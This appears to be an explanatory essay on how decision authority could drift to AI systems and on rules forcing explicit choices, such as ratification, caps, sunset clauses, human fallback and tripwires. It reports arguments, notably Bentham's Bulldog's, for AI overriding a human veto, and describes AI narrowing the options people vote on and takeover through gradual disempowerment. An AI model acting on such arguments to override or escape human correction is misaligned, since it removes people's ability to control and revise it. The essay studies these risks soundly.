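# Forcing explicit decisions before authority passes to AI: ratification, caps, sunset clauses, human fallback and tripwires

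## What does delegating decisions to AI mean, and why might nobody ever decide to do it?

Delegating to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person used to make. A bank delegates when its software approves loans that a loan officer used to approve, and a programmer delegates when a coding tool chooses how to store the data. Most such choices are small, and many turn out well. But some AI researchers worry that delegation could spread through many steps, each taken for a good reason, until AI systems make most of the important decisions in an institution or a whole society without any board, parliament or electorate having considered whether they should. One possible response is a rule that makes somebody consider it, for example by requiring a vote before an agency automates a class of decisions, or by ending the agency's permission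 after a few years.

### Advice, execution and final authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition excludes the most trivial outsourcing, such as to a software subroutine, but includes fully autonomous agents, which may pursue any number of sub-goals without asking permission. Within that range, it helps to distinguish advice, execution and final authority. An AI system advises when it recommends an option and a person chooses. It executes when a person sets the goal and the system chooses how to reach it and carries out the steps. Final authority is the right to approve, refuse or reverse a result. An institution can leave that right with a person even when a machine does everything else.

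The right to decide may not mean much in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management, borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore gain real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions.

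Advice looks harmless because the person can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, points out that this freedom belongs to a single exchange, whereas reliance builds up over a relationship. Someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the checking stops, and a year later the driver cannot reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals never changed. Oberman turns the example into a model in which ε stands for the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange, ε takes a new value:

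new ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η measures how much a message builds reliance, and δ how fast reliance fades with disuse. Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02. Starting from zero, the advice governs more than half of the person's behaviour after eight exchanges, and the share levels off at η/(η + δ), or about 83%. No exchange differs in kind from the one before it. Oberman calls the formula a caricature, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own. But it shows how advice can turn into decision-making without any change in formal authority.

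Some evidence from software development suggests that approval quickly turns into habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from the AI company's coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for a user and that used to ask permission before many of its actions. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a careful reader would have approved them too. The company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. However, when the agent asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected 39% of them.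 People seem to use more judgement when approving an overall direction than when approving details one after another.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checking the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, reasoning that the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. Users who had set their own default kept it, and anyone could switch back, but users who did nothing had now delegated their approvals to the automated check.

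Deferring to AI is not always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, does not treat deference as a problem in itself or as a sign of disempowerment. Oversight can also change form. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. People who no longer approve each step may still be directing the work, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of who decides.

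### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed terms for the larger version of this problem in an online draft, *Types of Handoff to AIs*. Trust-handoff is the stage at which AI systems could do serious harm if they wanted to, and people rely on them not to. Decision-handoff is the stage at which AI systems make the important decisions, whoever holds the formal authority.

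Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI system write most of a codebase, and who would not notice a security hole put there on purpose, has handed off a little trust. A programmer who no longer chooses the file structure, and accepts every suggestion that does not look insane at a two-second glance, has handed off some decisions. For large-scale examples, Kokotajlo turns to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the same group. In its September 2027, thousands of copies of one system do a company's research, help to run its network security and start designing their own successor. People still give the orders, but if the system is disloyal they have probably already lost. In July 2028, on a more hopeful branch of the story, AI systems negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterparts and a human committee lets it pass. The committee could object, but each time it did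 so before, the system patiently explained why the objection was mistaken and the members came to agree.

Kokotajlo tests for decision-handoff by asking whose mind best predicts the decisions, regardless of who holds which title. In the example, a child king trusts a Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the Vizier's mind and ignore the king's. The same test applies to any office in which a person signs what a machine prepares.

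People can hand trust and decisions to AI systems at different times. They usually hand over trust first, perhaps by many months, because a system can become dangerous long before anyone lets it set policy. Handing over decisions first would require controls so tight that AI systems could decide everything important and still be unable to seize power, which Kokotajlo finds hard to imagine. Even if a system is trustworthy, people may not want it to make the decisions. A nonprofit's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive is honest and would step down if asked, and still not want that person's values to set the organisation's course. On a smaller scale, a hospital hands over both decisions and trust when it lets an AI system manage much of a patient's treatment because it outperforms the staff, since the system could then kill the patient.

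Handoffs differ in degree along several dimensions. The later essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, which builds on Kokotajlo's terms, considers handoff at the scale of a single AI company, a government, a coalition of governments and humanity as a whole. Scope also varies, since a company might hand over its research choices but keep control of its dealings with governments. Human scrutiny can range from none, as with an autonomous drone during combat, to a panel of opinionated people who veto whatever looks bad to them. If the panel thinks hard enough about each decision, nothing has been handed off. Trust also depends on whether people rely on one system or on many systems from rival companies that watch each other, and on how easily those systems could do harm.

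A reader of Kokotajlo's draft objected that trust-handoff varies along too many sliding scales to work well as an event. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can show that a prediction of its date was wrong. Kokotajlo agreed that the concepts should be easier to measure. The reader also doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. This doubt matters more than the dispute over terms, because careful developers also plan to extend trust gradually. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes a system of checks in which AI agency expands in increments as trust grows, while people keep the ability to correct the models. This is a sensible way to extend trust, but it provides no natural occasion for someone to announce that control is about to pass to AI.

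### How sensible replacements could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that such a drift could end badly. The paper uses the term to mean that humans lose influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any seizure of power. It argues that this could happen even if no AI system is hostile or disobedient.

Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human wants, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them doing so openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, by being needed. Labour receives around 60% of American national income, and consumers, most of whom live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can stall or refuse to comply. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to underestimate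 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Replacing people with AI then weakens both forces. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, content and represented, much as some oil states need little from their populations and answer to them less. Systems that already reward harmful conduct will reward it more, since AI can pursue the same incentives more effectively. One part of society also can't simply rescue another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it when it no longer needs them. Eventually humans can neither command resources nor influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity would not recover.

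Authority can pass to AI easily because the people who delegate decisions to it have good reasons. A firm that insists on human review of every purchase loses ground to a rival that does not. This is competitive pressure, the loss that an actor suffers against its rivals if it delegates less or later than they do. States face it in military and economic affairs, as firms do in markets. A public administration adopts AI because AI works through the night, applies policy consistently and costs less. Students and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary when they arrive. Each choice can be right on its own terms and still reduce the influence that people hold collectively.

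The argument rests on a series of plausible mechanisms rather than on measurements, and some of its steps are weak. Much depends on how far institutions serve people because they need them, and how far laws, habits and beliefs would make them do so anyway. The assumption that people will be passive is also doubtful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology progresses without interruption while people slowly lose power. It notes that in one such account, AI systems take over society's decisions without any challenge from people. Real societies do challenge technologies they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because companies enriched by AI will use their wealth to shape policy and opinion.

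People also need a specific decision or event to challenge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many contributors, in which no single agent causes a single defining event. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle decreases in human control until they have already ceded authority. If the critics are right that the public would resist a handover it could see, a rule that makes the handover visible is more valuable, because it would prompt that resistance.

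### When a delegation can no longer be revised

A society can delegate a great deal to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. As long as these survive, people can correct a bad delegation. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to regain control.

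The right to revoke is the easiest of these to write down. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on a person's online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition of delegation: a user must be able to withdraw permission and end the agent's access, or the delegation begins to resemble a transfer of the account. An institution needs more than the written right, because a ministry may be free to cancel its contract for an AI system but have nobody left who can do the system's work.

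*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a right can become empty in this way. Human deliberation looks slow, so institutions delegate more. People lose the skills they no longer use, they can then no longer contest the systems' decisions, and the arrangement becomes irreversible. The paper sets this sequence around 2049 and presents it as a mechanism, not as something already observed. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* explains why the loss may go unnoticed. Reviewing someone else's solution does not exercise the ability to produce one, and reviews can sound competent long after that ability is gone. The problem is hardest to notice when the delegation performs well, because nothing forces anyone to try doing without it.

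A permission can therefore be easy to withdraw in its first year and close to impossible to withdraw in its tenth, even if its legal terms, including the cancellation clause, stay the same.

### A benefits agency with 10,000 claims a day

In an invented example, a public agency receives 10,000 claims a day for sickness and housing benefits. Its 400 caseworkers each decide 25 claims a day, spending a little under twenty minutes on each.

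The agency has a backlog, so it buys an AI system that reads each file and drafts a decision. A caseworker still reads the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. Because the drafts save time, each caseworker now handles 100 claims a day, spending under five minutes on each, and the agency lets the number of caseworkers fall to 100 as people retire. After a year, the managers notice that caseworkers rarely change the drafts for simple claims, those with complete documents and an undisputed income. They let the system decide these by itself, 6,000 a day. Caseworkers keep the harder claims and handle 50 a day each, so the agency needs only 80 of them. Over the next few years, the unit that runs the system widens its definition of a simple claim five times, each time after a satisfactory audit. By the end, the system decides 9,800 claims a day, and eight specialists handle the remaining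 200.

| Stage | What the AI system does | Claims a day left to people | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Nothing | 10,000 | 400 |
| Drafting | Drafts every decision for signature | 10,000, on paper | 100 |
| Simple claims | Decides 6,000 and drafts the rest | 4,000 | 80 |
| Nearly all claims | Decides 9,800 | 200 | 8 |

Nobody in this story behaves badly, and nobody proposes that a machine should decide who receives public support. The first step introduces an office tool, the second adds a shortcut for claims on which people and the machine already agreed, and the later steps adjust a setting. If anyone is asked to approve a step, they see only a modest change from the current arrangement, never the whole change from the first row of the table to the last.

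It is also hard to say afterwards when the handover took place. By the test of the king and the Vizier, decision-handoff may have come as early as the drafting stage, when an outsider could predict nearly every outcome by reading the draft. A small trust-handoff came later, when auditors were checking too few decisions to catch faults reliably. If they re-examine 50 of the 9,800 automated decisions each day, a fault that wrongly refuses 20 claims a day would turn up in their sample about once in ten days and look like an isolated slip. By then, some 200 people would have gone without money. The agency lost the means of revision last, although its director kept the right to switch the system off throughout. If the director did so, the agency's eight specialists could decide 200 claims a day at the old pace, and 49,000 would pile up in the first working week.

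### The parts of a decision-forcing mechanism

The agency lacked a decision point, a moment when an identified body must openly choose whether a delegation starts, grows or continues. A decision-forcing mechanism is a rule that creates a decision point and sets what happens if the body does not decide. Such a rule needs five parts.

The rule needs a trigger that determines when a decision is due. The trigger may be an event, a date or a number, such as the AI system first settling half of all claims without a signature. The rule also has to name who decides, which for a benefits agency could be the minister or a committee of the legislature. Otherwise the unit that runs the system will go on deciding by adjusting its settings. Whoever decides needs evidence beyond a low rate of corrections, because caseworkers may make few corrections when the AI's drafts are good or when they are too tired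 to notice errors. The agency could plant wrong drafts among the real ones and report how many the caseworkers caught, along with how many claims its staff could still decide without the AI system.

The default determines whether the delegation continues or stops if the body does nothing. A busy body often does nothing, so the default can matter more than all the other parts. The change to Anthropic's coding agent is a small example. The option to delegate approvals already existed, and the company changed what happened when users left the setting alone. Finally, the consequence enforces the outcome. Without it, the rule produces only a report that the agency can ignore. If the committee refuses, or the delegation stops by default, the affected claims must go back to caseworkers, and any decision the system still issues must have no legal effect.

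Proposals made for AI seldom go into such detail. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, although they regard limits of this kind mostly as stopgaps, and they do not specify who would decide at what moment, or what silence would mean. For working versions one has to look mainly to law, medicine and government, where five families of rule bear on the problem:

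- A ratification requirement denies a delegation any force until a named body approves it, so that the agency could not let the system decide simple claims before the legislature had voted.
- A delegation cap sets a fixed limit on the share, scope or speed of delegation, say 6,000 automated claims a day, which only a new decision can raise.
- A sunset clause ends the authority to delegate on a set date unless the deciding body renews it.
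- A mandate for fallback capacity obliges the institution to keep the people, skills, records and equipment that it would need to do the work without the AI system.
- A tripwire is a threshold, set in advance, whose crossing triggers a decision or a halt; here it would rest on a dependence metric, a measure of how much the institution relies on AI or how hard it would find it to stop.

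## Why insist on an explicit decision, and who thinks it is a mistake?

A rule that forces a decision leaves the outcome open. A legislature required to vote on automating benefit claims could vote to automate all of them. Supporters of such rules claim only that if important decisions pass to AI, people should have chosen this openly. They can still disagree about whether those decisions should pass to AI at all.

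The questions get mixed up partly because many people in the industry treat the outcome as fixed. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said that the industry largely expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments, which he called a "silent consensus" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). People expect this because it seems inevitable to them, and many of them do not think it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a big AI lab who did not want humanity to lose power permanently but could see no other future after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. To Teslo it sounded as if someone else had already settled the matter, but if everyone believes that, nobody actually makes the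 decision.

### What an open choice would add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument from legitimacy in a November 2026 post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have promised for millennia to make better and faster decisions than democracy can. Even if they were right, he argued, society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same holds for government by AI. On this view, good results cannot justify a transfer of power that nobody authorised. The argument leaves open whether a public could authorise one by an ordinary democratic vote. Such a vote raises no special difficulty if later voters can reverse it, but it is much harder to defend on democratic grounds if it ends self-government for good, because it then binds people who never took part.

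Consent also matters in practice, because people can still withhold it by refusing to work, pay or obey. Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that a state may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers or police, automate its offices and draw its revenue from data centres. A formal vote may then be the only kind of consent left. A government can easily ignore a vote once people have lost their leverage, which is a reason to hold the vote early.

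An explicit decision also identifies someone who has to answer for it. When the benefits agency widened its definition of a simple claim five times, no official answered for the combined change. Amodei, by contrast, thinks no single decision-maker should choose which tasks to automate, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers should each make some of the choices. That suits choices that mostly affect the chooser, such as whether to dictate a letter to a machine. It works less well for effects that appear only when many choices add up, because each chooser can truthfully deny having caused them.

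The total is also what people are most likely to miss. Ball warns of this in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website adapted from the Harvard lecture. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, gives the same warning in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* and adds that the change may even feel like a relief. A decision point does not remove the competitive pressure to delegate, but it can show somebody the total, though only if it covers the whole change since the beginning as well as the latest step.

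Finally, people who keep authority can hand it over next year, whereas people who have lost their skills, money and institutions may be unable to take it back. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a handover has a probability p of going well, which would be worth G, and otherwise does permanent harm L. Waiting a year costs C and reveals which of the two it would be. Handing over now has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. Waiting, and then handing over only if the news is good, is worth pG − C. So waiting is better whenever

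C < (1 − p) · L

If the chance of success is 90% and the possible harm (L) is 500, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as the loss from delaying (C) is no more than 50. This result depends heavily on how reversible a handover is and how much people learn during the year. If they could easily reverse a bad handover, L would be small and they would have little reason to wait. If they learned nothing, they would lose C and still face the same risk. Strictly, this is an argument for waiting, and it supports forcing a decision only because drift removes the option to wait before anyone has compared waiting with going ahead.

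### The case for handing over

Some people in AI safety defend handover because they think trustworthy AI systems in positions of control might serve human interests better than human officials do. They put human interests first, and so distinguish their position from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at humans' expense. They think the state exists to provide order, coordination and redistribution, and that citizens should care more about how well it does so than about who runs it.

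One such defence, from October 2026, describes several forms a handover could take. In a weak form, the armed forces consist of AI systems loyal to democracy rather than to any president or general. Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and that safeguard would be lost if machines that obey whoever commands them replaced the soldiers. AI systems that also refuse would preserve it, but democracy would then depend on their values. In a stronger form, a constitutional amendment lets an AI system run for president of the United States. The defence asks why voters should reject a candidate who is abler, kinder and more honest than every human rival. In a third form, each citizen trains an AI representative that votes and negotiates for them unless they override it.

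The AI president would require a far more explicit decision than the AI army, even though it sounds more radical. Three quarters of the states would have to ratify the constitutional amendment, the candidate would have to win an election, and the term would end after four years. Someone who objects only to drift would have little reason to oppose it. A government could arrive at the AI army through years of procurement contracts and training specifications, without any vote on whether machines should be the last defenders of the constitution. The AI army might also be harder to undo.

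In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that most high-stakes decisions should pass to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and revise their values. Such systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that it took for granted, and present ones probably do too. The author guesses that a future without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of one built on a compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. In response to the worry that people would lose their say, the author argues that most future minds may be digital, so human rule could disenfranchise far more beings than it protects. People could keep control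 of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use the rest of space.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand most critical decisions to AI yet. The post's conditions for doing so are strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, real skill at philosophy, openness to changing their values, stable preferences, immense cognitive superiority over people, and a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company. It is less clear who would check these six conditions if the handover were gradual. Bentham's Bulldog expects discrete decisions to arise anyway, because a full handover would eventually require giving AI control over the legal system. That is a guess, and courts could instead hand over control gradually, like the benefits agency. They might let an AI system draft rulings, then let it decide small claims alone, and then keep raising the limit on what counts as small.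 The conditions would be only advisory unless some body had the authority to say that the systems had failed one.

The post also questions whether a good handover needs a deliberate choice, since each generation eventually takes control from the one before without a vote. But a society can refuse to delegate to AI, whereas death makes generational turnover unavoidable. A second comparison, with representative democracy, works better as an argument for explicit decisions. Voters give representatives defined powers for fixed terms, and representatives must then seek re-election.

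Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AI judgement would add most where people reject it, for instance on the suffering of wild animals, and so objects to a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. A footnote adds that the argument counts against efforts to make it harder for AI to make governmental decisions, which many decision-forcing mechanisms would do. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas political disputes are often about which outcomes are good, so voters have no agreed way to tell whether AI's judgement is better. An honest ballot would also have to tell voters that AI would use its new powers to do things they oppose, and they might still agree to that, though probably not often.

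The author challenges the argument from options in a similar way. Human institutions have kept harmful arrangements in place for very long periods, so the author sees no obvious reason to consider human control the safer starting point. The post still recommends making an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This would help only if the people at the convention could still govern.

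*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a position in between. The organisation expects that refusing to defer to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive, so the post considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic choices. People would keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth, and some human group or institution would remain able to correct the systems. If the first such systems are good enough, the author tentatively gives them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small lead over rivals, perhaps a month. The post also warns that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that more time would be much better. The plan depends on keeping risk management separate from questions of value, but decisions about risk made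 in an emergency can easily settle questions of value too, so someone would have to decide in advance which questions the AI systems may not settle.

### The dispute of November 2026

This argument reached a wider public on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. They reason the same way about medicine and disaster prevention: if AI comes to outperform people there, they think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people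 to keep control. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, including one from February that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already publicly taken the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that offering a cure for cancer in return for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports.

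Amodei replied within hours that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs, which he called a terrible idea, from AI that does tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks automating such tasks will save many lives, but he sees reasons to limit AI that builds its own successors, to slow some deployments that would disrupt jobs, and to be careful with AI safety work done by AI, which people may not be able to trust. He also accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with the reply. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe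 him*, considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Amodei's distinction is hard to apply. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more work and decision-making independently. Deciding one housing claim is a task, but deciding 9,800 of 10,000 claims a day, under a definition that the operators can widen, is a large part of governing who gets public support. AI development has the same problem. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models without meaningful human supervision, but The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the line should be. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock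 market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. A company can sincerely oppose government by AI and still automate one task after another without ever reaching a point where, by its own distinction, it should stop.

Some critics say that no AI company has a workable alternative to handover. They say company leaders know that people do not want one, speak vaguely of democracy, and hope that humanity and wiser AI systems will work something out. One proposed alternative is to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that people stay in charge, but this would probably need a cap on the pace of progress, and nobody has a good way to set one. The critics conclude that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. The November exchange partly supports them, because Wang, Altman and Amodei all stated what they opposed, but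 none of them named a body that would decide on a handover or said when it would decide. Still, the lack of a finished plan does not make a handover unavoidable. In the Harvard lecture, Ball pointed out that people who shared the silent consensus five or ten years ago would probably have predicted much higher joblessness by now, given what AI can do. Ball also admitted that this optimism could be wrong if autonomous companies begin to beat those run by people.

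### Agreements that only work early

Moorhouse (2026), in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, argues that delaying lasting commitments until people know more can destroy options as well as preserve them. Some agreements about the future benefit both sides only while neither knows who will come out ahead, just as people can insure a house only before lightning strikes it.

Moorhouse's main example concerns the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Each side has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could agree instead to take 5,000 each, which is almost exactly what the gamble yields on average. But suppose each side cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters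 as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Then the value of the gamble is

½ · log₁₀(10,000) + ½ · log₁₀(1) = ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units has the same value, because log₁₀(100) is 2. The agreement offers each side fifty times as much.

The gain shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain, and a side that is certain to win has no selfish reason to share anything. If one side's chance of winning rises to 95%, its gamble becomes worth 10^3.8, or about 6,300 guaranteed units, and it will refuse an even split. Moorhouse calculates that both sides would accept an even split only while each has a chance of winning between roughly 8% and 92%.

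This argument favours explicit decisions, provided they come early. Moorhouse thinks it could extend to companies, groups and individuals, so it may also apply to citizens. Citizens are likely to get better terms, such as a share of the wealth from AI or a veto over its use, if they negotiate while governments and companies still need their work and do not know how soon they could manage without it.

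Enforcement is the weak point, because a state that is about to win has a strong reason to break its promise and no higher authority can stop it. Moorhouse considers AI systems that would punish a breach even against the wishes of the state that built them, or a jointly built military under AI control. These would deter a breach only if their owners could not switch them off. An agreement meant to keep power divided among people might therefore require them to give AI the power of enforcement irrevocably, using untested technology. Moorhouse is unsure whether such an agreement is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

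### Objections to forcing a vote

A vote can produce a bad answer and make it hard to change. Ball expects that governments will build much of the governance of advanced AI in a state of crisis, which is a poor time for lasting choices. A frightened parliament might ban a useful system for a generation, or approve a dangerous one and consider the matter closed. Moorhouse suggests safeguards for early agreements that would also suit votes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A decision could become void if its makers had seriously misjudged what they could have known at the time. It could also commit only part of what is at stake, much as Moorhouse would cap what anyone can stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

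Reviews only partly answer this objection. A party that has grown stronger by the review date will demand better terms, and if both sides expect this, they may race to prepare for it. An agency that can no longer work without its AI system will be a powerful advocate for renewal. Legislators can usually revisit a refusal, but an approval may make the agency so dependent on the system that the next vote is a formality.

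Delay also harms people. If an AI system would prevent ten deaths a day, a ninety-day approval process means 900 deaths that it could have prevented, and the families will probably never know that the system could have helped. Bentham's Bulldog adds that during rapid technological change, people may be too slow to make some decisions well. Part of the reply is to limit what has to wait. An AI that drives a car or develops a cancer drug is performing a task, and ordinary safety rules could govern that task while a legislature debates who should set transport or health policy. Altman's remark about cancer relies on the same distinction, since patients don't have to give up their vote to get a cure. Institutions can also prepare a decision while they test the system, so that the vote adds little time.

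Delay would still do some harm, and the inequality above shows how to weigh it. Even a short delay may do more harm than it prevents when a mistake is easy to reverse, but if a mistake would be permanent, a long delay can be justified even if many people die because of it. A rule that imposes the same wait on every delegation gets both cases wrong. The count should also include people harmed by haste, such as the 20 people a day whose claims the benefits agency wrongly refused before anyone noticed the fault.

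The hardest objection to answer is that a formal vote may legitimise a transfer that people do not understand. Moorhouse gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums. Every seller had formally agreed, yet a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth. AI could make this problem worse by shaping the question people vote on. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled several ways people could lose control of decisions, and Boudreaux regards agenda control as the most subtle, because people never learn about the options the AI system left out. A committee that relies on AI for its briefing papers could vote freely on a choice the system had already narrowed.

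Without a vote, people would understand no more and would have less to contest. A vote gives opponents a deadline and a reason to explain the drawbacks. Still, an uninformed yes can be worse than no vote, because the institution can later tell its critics that the public agreed. Moorhouse considers limiting early agreements to people who can show that they understand the stakes, but concedes that people would disagree about where to set the bar. No democracy could apply such a test to its voters. Narrowing the question seems more practical. Voters and legislators are poorly placed to judge whether humanity should trust AI, but they are better able to judge whether a particular system should settle housing claims without a human signing off for the next three years, especially if some of the evidence comes from people who neither built the system nor depend on it.

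## How would a ratification requirement work?

A ratification requirement would make a named body decide a question of that size before the delegation takes effect. The closest working models come from the European Union (EU), whose member states transferred powers in stages over half a century and came to worry that nobody had decided how much to transfer overall.

Germany and Britain both tried to make further transfers of power to the EU explicit decisions. The Lisbon Treaty gave the EU new powers and several ways to gain more without a new treaty. On 30 June 2009 Germany's constitutional court accepted the treaty but barred the government from completing ratification until parliament had a firmer say over those further gains, according to the court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). Britain's European Union Act 2011 created a "referendum lock",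 under which voters would have to approve further transfers of power. Both rules concern governments, so they bear on AI only by analogy.

### What needs approval

The British Act combined a list with a general test. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *European Union Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011), some steps always required a referendum, among them adopting the euro and giving up border controls. For most other treaty changes, a minister had to judge whether they transferred competence, meaning a subject on which the EU may act, or power. A transfer of power could take four forms:

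- Britain gave up its veto in a listed area.
- Britain lost an "emergency brake", a right to halt certain EU decisions.
- An EU body gained the ability to impose obligations on Britain.
- An EU body gained new or wider powers to impose sanctions on Britain.

Merely using a power that the EU already had did not count.

The loss of a veto is the most instructive of the four because the decisions cover the same subject as before and only the ability to refuse disappears. At the benefits agency, a caseworker can veto a decision by withholding their signature. When the agency lets its AI system decide simple claims alone, it transfers power to the system even if every claimant gets the same answer as before.

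The Lisbon Treaty lets the EU add to the list of serious cross-border crimes on which it can legislate, as crime develops. Although each addition formally uses an existing clause, the German court held that it extends EU powers in substance, and required a German statute each time. The court relied on a general principle that parliament may not let the EU decide the extent of its own powers. The benefits agency extended its AI system's authority in a similar way when it widened its definition of a simple claim five times. Applied to the agency, the court's principle would forbid the unit that runs the system from defining which claims the system decides.

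Neither model would cover the agency's first step. Caseworkers still signed the decisions after the system began drafting them, so a test of formal authority would not have triggered a requirement for approval. A rule for AI therefore also needs a test of what happens in practice, such as the share of drafts that caseworkers sign unchanged.

German law already has a ratification requirement for automated decisions. Since 2017, the federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. But for social benefits, parliament permitted automation across the whole field at once. A social agency may automate any decision as long as nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it, so an agency in Germany could have gone from 6,000 automated claims a day to 9,800 without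 returning to parliament. The constitutional court forbids such blanket permissions when parliament transfers powers to the EU.

### Who approves, and by what majority

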